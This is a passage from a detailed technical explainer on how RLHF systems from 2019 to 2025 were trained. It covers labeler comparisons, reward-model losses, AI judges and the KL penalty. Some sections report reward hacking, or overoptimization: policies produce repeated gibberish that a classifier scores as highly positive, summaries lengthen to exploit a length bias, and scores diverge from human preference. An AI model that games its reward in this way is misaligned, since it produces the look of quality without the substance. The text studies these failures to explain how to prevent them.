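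In the full procedure, labelers rated the sources, marked how well each claim was supported, compared the two answers on several qualities and then gave an overall verdict. They could call the answers equally good, which OpenAI counted as a 50% chance of either winning when training the reward model. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so collecting about 21,500 of them took roughly 3,600 hours.

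The researchers trained the reward model only on the overall verdict from each comparison, and merged "much better" with "better". They tried teaching it to predict some of the other ratings as well, but this didn't make it much more accurate. For most of the project, they required the full procedure on only 10% of comparisons and made everything except the verdict optional on the rest. They hired 56 contractors, most of them with university degrees, and the five most active supplied about half the data.

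To get more comparisons from each request, Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's labelers rate between four and nine answers individually and then rank them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Labelers could give similar answers the same rank, but the researchers dropped those ties from training.

About 40 contractors did this work, after a screening test that reflected the wider range of requests. Candidates had to spot sensitive content, rank answers much as the researchers did and write careful replies to delicate requests. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement with their own judgements on sensitive content and rankings, but made the final selection subjectively.

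Under their instructions, labelers put helpfulness to the user first when ranking answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The evaluations therefore partly measured qualities that had been secondary in the training rankings.

### Conversations and weekly updates

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues built the comparison into a chat. The worker typed a message, saw two replies, chose one and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers usually chose the more helpful reply, but in a separate task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. They also marked how strongly they preferred the chosen reply, and the researchers discarded the weakest preferences.

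This team supervised the choices far less than OpenAI had. It recruited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and added others from Upwork. It selected people mainly by reading their conversations, expecting that those who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge well. It warned workers against rewarding false statements but otherwise largely let them decide what counted as helpful. Workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

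Bai and colleagues had tried more conventional checks. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who discussed difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because their conversations involved harder choices. The models also kept changing, so scores from different weeks weren't comparable. The researchers decided that varied conversations from many people might be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

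Anthropic also returned to what it called online training, but with much less frequent updates than in 2019. For about five weeks, the team collected comparisons from workers using its newest models, and trained new preference models and policies roughly once a week. Each round started a new training run on all the data so far, so no labels had to arrive while a policy was training. In practice, this was OpenAI's batch method on a short cycle. The team ran several versions of the assistant at once, partly to keep the replies varied.

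To test the benefit of fresh comparisons, the researchers trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the initial model. The other was an even mixture of data from the initial model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly models. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. This is stronger evidence for fresh comparisons than the noisy 2019 results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, since best-of-n sampling supplied a third of the mixture. The workers may also have improved at the task during the project.

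DeepMind's Sparrow used a similar format, in which labelers chose the best next line of an unfinished conversation. When the system had searched the web, the labelers saw four replies, two with quoted evidence and two without.

### How often people agreed

In 2019, two researchers chose the same one of four Reddit summaries 61% of the time. In 2020, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a set of pairs. These percentages can't be compared directly, because random choices would agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. A simple correction subtracts the chance rate from the observed agreement and divides by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

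(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Who made the choices | Options | Agreement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: two researchers, Reddit summaries | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| 2019: researcher and labeler, sentiment | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| 2019: researcher and labeler, Reddit summaries | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| 2020: researcher and labeler, supervised model's summaries | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
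| 2020: researcher and labeler, estimate for all training data | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| WebGPT: researcher and labeler | 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| InstructGPT: two labelers | 2, taken from rankings | 73% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic: researcher and crowdworker | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for Reddit as the agreement between researchers and labelers. Its more detailed appendix lists those as agreement between labelers, and the table here follows the appendix.)

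Even after the correction, labelers agreed with the researchers on Reddit summaries much more in 2020 than in 2019, when they agreed only a little. But the correction doesn't adjust for how similar the options were. In the 2020 project, agreement ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labelers compared two summaries by the same reinforcement-learned policy, to about 85%, when the best labelers compared the easiest pairs. Anthropic's figure may be low partly because the conversations were difficult to judge, and its researchers suspected that the 320 examples they checked were an unusually poor sample.

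In 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer from three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues mostly did the same. Stiennon's team also found that the reward model generally became less accurate when they removed low-confidence choices, and that removing the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. That may explain how Anthropic got a useful preference model from such noisy data.

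Agreement also depends on whom a laboratory asks. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the excluded group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than a few individuals' habits. But all the labelers had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, and the researchers acknowledged that this pool didn't represent everyone the system would affect.

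### From human to AI judges

Anthropic replaced part of this work with a model in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a written principle and two replies to a harmful request, and asked which reply fitted the principle better. The model's answers became the comparisons for harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and the rest of the training loop stayed much the same.

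In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested whether a language model could replace human labelers on the 2020 paper's task of summarizing Reddit posts. They trained one summarizer on OpenAI's human comparisons and another on comparisons made by a language model. Human evaluators preferred the first to a supervised model 73% of the time and the second 71%. This suggests that, for short summaries, AI judges could do nearly as well as the carefully managed labelers of 2020.

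AI judges later became common in published training recipes. For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI had GPT-4o score four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then turned the scores into pairs. OpenAI had dropped numerical ratings in 2019, but here one model did all the scoring, so there were no differences between labelers to correct. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes a model that compares its own answers using written criteria. In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses the company's constitution to help produce its own training data, including rankings of possible responses.

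People still make some of the comparisons. In 2025, Nvidia released HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of more than 40,000 human comparisons covering general requests, science, programming and several languages. People also write the principles and check whether an AI judge's choices match their own. The leading laboratories rarely publish how many of their comparisons come from people and how many from AI, so AI's overall share is unknown. But the published recipes show that a developer can train a capable assistant with AI judges making most or all of the comparisons, which none of the six systems attempted.

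## The reward model

The reward model turns labelers' choices into scores for reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic changed many details between 2019 and 2022 but kept almost the same formula for linking scores to choices.

### From choices to scores

Ziegler and colleagues assumed that labelers usually pick the output with the highest score, but not always. Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score for output y given input x. With four outputs, y₀ to y₃, the predicted chance that a labeler picks output b is

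exp(r(x, y_b)) / [exp(r(x, y₀)) + exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) + exp(r(x, y₃))].

This function is called a softmax. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the four chances add up to one. Training minimizes a quantity called the loss, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the chance the model gave to the output the labeler picked:

loss = −log [exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))].

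(The equation printed in the 2019 paper leaves out the minus sign. Taken literally, it would train the model to give low scores to the outputs people chose.)

Suppose four summaries, A to D, have scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 0.61, which add up to about 5.97. The model therefore predicts that a labeler will choose A 46% of the time, B 28%, C 17% and D 10%. The loss is 0.79 if the labeler chooses A and 2.29 if they choose D, in which case training makes a larger correction. In both cases, training raises the score of the chosen summary and lowers the other three, each in proportion to the chance the model had given it.

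Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers two summaries at a time, so their loss has only two scores in it:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

y_w is the summary the labeler chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the 2019 loss with two options instead of four. If r_w and r_l are the two summaries' scores, the softmax for the chosen summary is exp(r_w) / [exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)]. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_w) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_w − r_l))], which is σ(r_w − r_l). When the scores differ by 1, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring summary is 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

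The two-option formula is known as the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. They assigned each competitor a positive strength and set its chance of winning equal to its share of the two competitors' combined strength. A reward score is the logarithm of such a strength, and the 2019 softmax applies the same rule to four competitors. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve on a different scale. Bai and colleagues, who reported both Elo ratings and reward scores, equate one point of reward with about 174 Elo points.

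Under this model, the size of the gap between two scores represents how far people agree. Labelers split four to three over the two summaries of the wedding-dress post, and the loss for those seven votes is lowest when the gap is log(4/3), or about 0.29. But the gap doesn't show why they disagreed. All seven may have found the choice close, or four may care most about coverage and three about accuracy. The gap is the same in both cases, and a policy trained on these scores will lean towards whatever the majority wanted.

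The softmax also assumes that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of the others. In the example, A should beat B 62% of the time whether or not C and D are also shown. The assumption would fail if C were nearly a copy of A, since C would take most of its votes from A. This could easily have happened in 2019, when the four outputs usually came from the same policy and were often similar. Comparing two outputs at a time avoids the problem.

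### Turning a language model into a reward model

The last layer of a language model takes a vector of numbers computed from the text so far and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the vector has 1,280 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. To make a reward model, they added a new layer, with random initial weights, that turns the vector into a single number. The network reads the input and the output together, and the number it produces at the end is the reward.

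The laboratories took the rest of the reward model's network from different language models. Ziegler and colleagues started from the reference model, and did so again each time they retrained the reward model, even though the policy had changed by then. Stiennon and colleagues started from their supervised summarizer, and Nakano and colleagues started from a WebGPT model trained on demonstrations.

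The InstructGPT paper gives two different starting points for its reward model. In the main text, Ouyang and colleagues write that the reward model started from the supervised model. In the appendix, they write that, for "historical reasons", the final version started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 already fine-tuned on public language datasets, mostly question answering. They got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model, so the choice probably mattered little.

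Both OpenAI papers and InstructGPT trained the reward model on each comparison only once. These networks have hundreds of millions or billions of parameters but only tens of thousands of comparisons to learn from, so they can easily memorize the answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that extra passes over the data quickly made the model worse at predicting new choices. With so little training, chance also affected the result. Stiennon and colleagues found that it varied with the order of the data and the random starting weights in the new layer, so they trained three to ten versions and kept the best one.

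Training leaves the zero point of the scores undetermined, because the loss depends only on differences between scores and adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Ziegler and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the scores so that the reference model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without this step, the scale could have changed each time they retrained the reward model. The KL penalty is subtracted from the reward, so doubling the scale of the scores would have halved the penalty's relative strength.

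As a side effect of rescaling, a score gap of 1 means one standard deviation of the reference model's scores rather than a 73% chance of winning. Stiennon and colleagues only shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with the labelers' demonstrations. A positive score then means, roughly, that an output is better than the human examples.

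Even with the average fixed, scores for different posts are not strictly comparable. Labelers only compared summaries of the same post, so raising the scores of all summaries of one post and lowering those of another by the same amount would not change the loss. This matters little for training the policy, which is given each post and only has to find the best summary of it.

### Why the policy and the reward model stayed separate

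In 2019, the policy and the reward model both began as copies of the same language model, so Ziegler and colleagues tried combining them in one network with two outputs. This would have saved computation, since the network would process each text only once. They also hoped that training the network to write summaries would make it better at judging them, so the reward model would keep up with the policy and be harder to exploit.

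Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to use one network for both the reward model and the policy, but none of the attempts worked. Training used two million episodes (outputs written and scored) but at most 60,000 labels, so there were more than 30 episodes for each label. If the network saw each label only once, training on the policy's task would overwhelm what it had learned from the labels, but repeating the labels to compensate would make it memorize them. Ziegler and colleagues left the problem to future work, and the 2020 paper also used separate networks.

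### Ties, rankings and a smaller grader

Neither of these losses allows for the ties in WebGPT's data, so Nakano and colleagues counted half a win for each answer:

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

where d is the difference between the two scores. This is lowest when d is 0, so each tie pulls the two scores together. Dropping ties, as InstructGPT's team did, is easier but discards the information that two answers are about equally good.

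When Ouyang and colleagues first trained InstructGPT's reward model, they shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, and the model overfitted after a single pass. In a ranking of K answers, each answer appears in K − 1 pairs, so with nine answers the model could train on the same text eight times in one pass.

They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking together and averaging their losses:

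loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with the sum taken over every pair in the ranking. The model now makes one update for the whole group. It also has to read each of the nine answers only once, and can then compare the nine scores in every combination, which saves much computing. Because of the averaging, a ranking of nine answers counts no more than a ranking of four. The reward model became considerably better at predicting choices it hadn't seen.

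InstructGPT split each ranking into pairs, so its loss is the 2020 loss applied to each pair. It could instead have treated a ranking as a series of 2019-style choices, in which the labeler picks the best of nine answers, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on.

InstructGPT's reward model was also much smaller than its largest policy. Ouyang and colleagues used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, including the one with 175 billion parameters. Stiennon and colleagues had used reward models the same size as their policies, as had Nakano and colleagues in their main WebGPT tests. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, and reinforcement learning with it would have needed much more compute. In early experiments, policies trained with the smaller reward model were just as good. This may be because recognizing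 a good answer is easier than writing one, although the paper doesn't test that explanation.

Reward models were also useful for evaluating other models. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on demonstrations, it got worse at predicting new demonstrations after one pass through the data. But the reward model's scores and labelers' ratings kept improving with more passes, so the team trained for 16 passes and chose its final supervised models by reward score. Nakano and colleagues used a separate reward model in place of human judges in many of their WebGPT experiments.

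### Learning from public rankings first

Human comparisons are expensive to collect, but websites already contain many human judgements. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a stage called preference model pretraining, between ordinary pretraining and training on labelers' choices. Anthropic's researchers built millions of pairs from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reverted as vandalism. Their loss was log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)), which is equivalent to the 2020 formula.

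Askell and colleagues found that training the model to match a text with the right label usually worked better than the obvious method of training it to score the more popular of two answers higher. When answer A ranked above answer B, they attached labels to the texts and made two new pairs. The model had to score "GOOD" with A above "BAD" with A, and "BAD" with B above "GOOD" with B.

With 500 pairs of task-specific data, models prepared in this way were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than models pretrained on the plain rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was about 2 points. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained on rankings learns in detail how one website ranks its content, then has to unlearn this for a task with different standards. An experiment with artificial data seemed to support this.

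The extra stage helped most when the model was large and the labelers' data was scarce. With 500 pairs, it clearly improved models above about a billion parameters but did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less. The tests included the 2020 summary comparisons, a test of common sense and several sets of ethical questions, none of which closely resemble Stack Exchange or Wikipedia vandalism. Bai and colleagues then used this stage to train the preference models behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

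In the same paper, Askell and colleagues tested when training on comparisons works better than training on imitation. On the 2020 summaries, a model trained on comparisons was far better at identifying the summary people preferred than one trained only to imitate the preferred summaries. On computer programs that either passed their tests or failed, the two did about equally well. Askell and colleagues concluded that comparisons help most when quality is a matter of degree. But their models had already been trained on a lot of code, which made imitation unusually strong, and they note that other researchers had found a larger benefit on mathematics problems with much less data.

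### How accurate the models were

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the output the labeler chose. Disagreement between labelers limits this accuracy. If two labelers working independently agree on 70% of pairs, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual labeler at most about 82% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with individual labelers 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, while labelers agreed with one another 69% of the time. It agreed with the researchers 78% of the time, about as often as the labelers did and slightly more often than the researchers agreed among themselves. The model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another because it learns from thousands of choices by many people,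 so some of their individual mistakes cancel out. The majority choice of three or more labelers agreed with the researchers 84% of the time.

Anthropic's results were similar. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, its largest preference model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices.

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons to see what would improve accuracy. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues found that data helped more than model size. Doubling the comparisons added about 1.8 points, and doubling the parameters added about 0.4, although that trend was noisy.

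These rates imply quite different gains from using a larger reward model. The smallest and largest models in the 2020 test are a little over six doublings apart, so at 1.8 points per doubling, accuracy would rise by about 11 points. WebGPT's models ranged from 760 million to 175 billion parameters, nearly eight doublings, but at 0.4 points per doubling the gain would be only about 3 points. One possible reason for the difference is that WebGPT had only about 16,000 comparisons for training, so the amount of data may have limited accuracy more than model size did. The two projects also differed in tasks, labelers and range of model sizes, so neither pair of rates is a general law. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose fairly steadily with both data and model size on Anthropic's conversations, but less regularly on some other data, including the 2020 summaries.

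Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a model is. If the scores fit the formula, people should prefer the higher-scoring of two replies 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained only on helpfulness matched this predicted curve very well, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. Accuracy fell when both replies had high scores, as replies from a successfully trained policy do.

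Some errors were also confident. In a test written by Anthropic's researchers, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests searching Google. In the other, it explains fluently but gets the number of electors wrong. The preference models strongly favoured the fluent reply. The example was unfamiliar to them, because the researchers had written both replies and the models had trained only on text from language models. Even so, the largest preference model's three most confident mistakes in that test were all of this type.

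### Small edits, swapped roles and length

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether their reward models responded to the meaning of a summary or only to its general style. They asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other labelers, who didn't know which version had been edited, to choose between the two. In another test, they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that, for example, the person who had been left became the one who left. The paper's main text and appendix give slightly different figures for these tests, and the table uses those from the appendix.

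| Version that should score higher | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | Labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved by an edit, all cases | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| Improved by an edit that made it longer | 87% | 89% | 89% |
| Improved by an edit that made it shorter | 64% | 66% | 76% |
| Original, against one with the roles swapped | 93% | 97% | not tested |
| Post's title, against the title written twice | 85% | 58% | not tested |
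| Summary of an embarrassing story, against the same summary with "What should I do?" added | 34% | 75% | not tested |

The reward models were sensitive to small changes in meaning, and nearly always scored the original summary higher than a version in which people's roles were swapped. Such a swap would barely change a ROUGE score, since most of the words stay the same. The reward models still made odd mistakes. One summary described a friend who smashed the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula, and ended by saying that the writer had lost a good friend. When a labeler corrected "friend" to "phone", the score fell by 0.64.

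The last row of the table probably reflects the training data. Most of the posts asked for advice, often about relationships, so a summary ending with "What should I do?" was usually appropriate. The smaller model scored summaries higher with the question added, even on a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking for advice. The larger model usually avoided that mistake, but was much worse than the smaller one at penalizing a title written twice.

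The clearest bias was towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary and made it longer, the larger reward model scored the new version higher as often as people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model did so 10 percentage points less often than people. Labelers were also more likely to choose improvements that added words, so the model seems to have learned their tendency and exaggerated it.

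Other figures in the paper also suggest a bias toward longer summaries. In pairs of Reddit summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers chose the longer one 57% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 60% of the time. For news articles, always choosing the longer summary would have matched labelers' choices 62.4% of the time, not far below the larger reward model's 66.5%. (The main text gives 62.4% as the smaller reward model's accuracy on news, but the appendix gives 62.4% for length and 64.8% for the model.) Even a bias of a few points can matter because training can reinforce it many times, and summaries from policies trained on these scores grew to the maximum length.

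### What has joined the reward model since

This type of reward model reads an output once and produces a score, without looking anything up, working through a calculation or giving a reason. By 2026, developers had several alternatives and often combined them with this type of model.

For some tasks, a program can check the result. The Allen Institute's 2024 Tulu 3 recipe included a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only if its mathematical answer was correct or its reply followed an instruction that a program could check, such as a word limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used similar rules for mathematics and programming when it trained R1, its 2025 reasoning model. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for those tasks because the model being trained could exploit them. It still used reward models trained on preferences for general requests, which rules could not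 check.

For tasks a program can't check, such as writing a tactful letter of condolence, developers increasingly use a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or picks a winner. People can read the reasoning and change the written criteria without collecting new comparisons, and the grader can reason longer about difficult cases. It also costs more to run than a model that outputs one number, and it can still favor a fluent but false answer. Kimi K2 graded its own answers to open-ended requests, and Moonshot kept retraining it as a grader on tasks whose answers a program could check.

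The older type of reward model, which outputs only a score, remains in use. Nvidia used its HelpSteer3-Preference comparisons to train both this type and one that reasons in text first. In 2022, DeepMind supplemented the single score for Sparrow with a separate model that estimated whether a reply broke a rule.

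## The KL penalty and overoptimization

The developers of all six systems used a KL penalty to limit overoptimization, but at very different strengths. By 2025, several published training recipes no longer included it.

### The modified reward

For an input x and an output y, Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference model does. β is the number of points subtracted for each nat of drift from the reference model. Suppose the reference model would write a summary once in a million attempts, and the policy writes it once in a thousand. The ratio is 1,000, its natural logarithm is 6.9, and at β = 0.05 the summary loses about 0.35 points. If the policy writes an output less often than the reference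 model does, that output gains points instead. But the average penalty over everything the policy writes equals β times the KL divergence, which can't be negative.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] = Σₜ log [π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / ρ(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)].

Nakano and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both describe a penalty applied at every token, with the reward model's score added at the end. The total is the same as if the penalty were applied once to the whole text, but the token-level version shows where the drift happened. If a summary is ordinary except for one strange word, most of the penalty falls on that word.

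In the 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05, and their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended up 14 nats from its reference model. A typical summary was therefore about a million times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. Over 48 tokens, that makes each token about 1.3 times as probable on average. The average penalty was 0.7 points. When two summaries differ by that much on the reward model's scale, labelers should prefer the higher-scoring one about 67% of the time.

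The penalty can also be split into two terms, −β log π and +β log ρ. The first is an entropy bonus. It rewards the policy for outputs it gives a low probability, which keeps the outputs varied. The second rewards outputs to which the reference model gives a high probability.

### Training without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues tested training with both parts missing. They trained the policy to continue passages from novels, using the classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward and no KL penalty. The paper prints two continuations for each of three passages, and all six are identical: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. It had been trained to tell good reviews from bad ones, and that training did not cover strings like this.

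The researchers then added an entropy bonus without the reference model. The continuations differed from one another but were still gibberish, with phrases like "Love this ride instantly" between broken pieces of words. Their average score was as high as before. Variety alone doesn't keep a policy writing English, so the penalty also needs the term that uses the reference model.

Nakano and colleagues gave a more theoretical reason for leaving a separate entropy bonus out of WebGPT. Such a bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every token the same probability. A real language model is a more sensible reference, because the uniform one depends on how the vocabulary happens to be divided. Splitting one token into two interchangeable ones would change the uniform reference even though the language stayed the same.

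### The best possible policy

For any reward and any β, there is a formula for the policy that maximizes the modified reward:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible outputs, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Ziegler and colleagues state the result without a proof, but the proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/ρ) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r in the modified reward makes ρ cancel:

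R = β log Z − β log(π/π*).

Averaged over the policy's outputs, the last term is β times the KL divergence of π from π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same, so the average modified reward is highest when the policy is π*.

Suppose only two outputs are possible. The reference model produces A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of B against A by exp(1/β).

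| β | Odds of B multiplied by | How often the best policy writes B | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 15% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

The reward barely changes the policy when β is high, but as β is lowered the policy comes to produce almost nothing but B. Most of this change happens over a fairly narrow range of β values, which is one reason researchers have to tune β by experiment.

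The formula includes the reference model's probabilities, so an output that the reference model would never write stays impossible, however high its score. A rare output needs a higher score than a common one to become equally likely, but at β = 0.05, an output that is a million times rarer than another needs to score only 0.7 points higher. The penalty makes the reward model's errors harder to exploit, but a large enough error still outweighs it.

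Trained policies fall short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each level of drift from the reference model, a small version of GPT-2. They drew many continuations from that model and weighted each by exp(r/β), though large amounts of drift would have required too many samples to estimate. After the usual two million training episodes, their policies were still well below the estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap. The final policy therefore depends on how long it trains as well as on β.

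### Holding the drift at a target

Chance matters too. Runs that used the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with very different amounts of drift. A policy that drifts further can usually reach a higher reward, so it was hard to tell whether one run was better than another or had merely gone further. For some experiments, including the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues chose the drift in advance and let a simple controller adjust β:

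e = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

The controller raises β when the KL divergence from the reference model is above its target, and lowers it by the same rule when the divergence is below. With a target of 10 nats, a policy at 11 nats has an error of 0.1, so β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error is 0.5, but the limit cuts it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. Since no single update can raise β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates, and a brief jump in the divergence has little effect.

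The KL target was 10 nats for the sentiment task and 6 for descriptiveness. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so on the sentiment task a typical token was about 1.5 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

For their summaries, the 2019 researchers fixed β instead, and the later OpenAI papers did the same. Nakano and colleagues combined a fixed β with a budget for total drift, and chose when to stop training by the reward model's score within that budget. They stopped the largest WebGPT policy at a drift of about 12 nats per episode, the 13-billion-parameter one at 6.8 and the smallest at 10.5. They found that stopping early could partly replace tuning β.

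### Which model to stay close to

The main change between 2019 and 2020 was the choice of reference model. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a pretrained model and sharpened its probabilities, making likely tokens more likely, because this improved the samples. For their main summarizer, the penalty pulled the policy towards a model of general web text.

From 2020, the reference model had usually already learned the task from demonstrations. This can improve the best policy even when the reward and β stay the same. In the example with A and B, let B be a good summary and A a poor one. At β = 0.5, the formula gives a best policy that writes B 45% of the time. If supervised training first raises B's probability under the reference model from 10% to 50%, the best policy writes it 88% of the time. Any bad habits in the reference model can also carry over, as copying did in 2019.

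For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues penalized the policy for drifting from a model trained on recordings of people browsing, rather than from the pretrained model. The pretrained model had not learned the text browser's commands, so a penalty for drifting from it would have discouraged the policy from using the browser at all.

The reference model for InstructGPT's KL penalty was the same supervised model that reinforcement learning started from. According to the paper's appendix, this model was trained for only two passes through the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. It is easy to confuse with the 16-pass supervised model, which the main text refers to and which Ouyang and colleagues used as a baseline in their evaluations.

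| System | Starting model, also used as the reference | β |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, style tasks | GPT-2, further trained on books | Adjusted during training |
| 2019, news summaries | GPT-2 | 0.1 |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | GPT-2 | 0.03 |
| 2020 | GPT-3-style model trained on Reddit summaries | 0.05 |
| WebGPT | GPT-3 trained on browsing demonstrations | 0.02 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 trained on demonstrations and some pretraining text | 0.02 |
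| Anthropic's assistant | Anthropic's model after context distillation, which trains it to behave as if it had a prompt describing a good assistant | 0.001 |

DeepMind also penalized Sparrow's policy for drifting from the model it started from.

The values of β are not directly comparable, partly because the 2019 rewards were on a different scale from the later ones.

The penalty also grows with length because it is summed over tokens. A drift of 0.3 nats per token comes to about 14 nats for a 48-token summary and 90 for a 300-token answer. At the same β, the penalty is more than six times as large for the longer text. This may be part of why the later systems, which wrote longer answers, used smaller values of β.

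Even so, Anthropic's penalty was very weak. Bai and colleagues reported that the drift usually stayed below 100 nats, so the average penalty was less than 0.1 points. They suspected that the penalty made little difference and might be unnecessary.

### Too little and too much

Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of InstructGPT with different values of β, the strength of the penalty, and had labelers rate the answers. Ratings were best when β was between about 0.01 and 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. These runs trained on pretraining text as well as the reward, so the penalty was useful even when something else was keeping the model near its original behaviour.

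Despite the penalty, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 after reinforcement learning on some public tests, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. The researchers tried to fix this in the 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising the penalty coefficient, β, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the declines remained, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked much better.

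One likely reason is that the penalty measures drift only on the answers the policy writes during training. Those answers were to customers' requests, so a model can stay close to GPT-3 on them and still change on a reading test that wasn't part of that training. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

### When higher scores mean worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues made the best-known early measurement of overoptimization in a language model. They trained several policies against the same reward model, each with a different β, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with ones Reddit users had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked the summaries less and less, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

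Small changes in β had large effects on how far a policy drifted from the reference model. Three of the 1.3-billion-parameter policies had the same starting model and the same reward model. Among these, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the drift fivefold, from 3.8 to 19 nats, and the policy with β = 0.07 drifted 9.4 nats.

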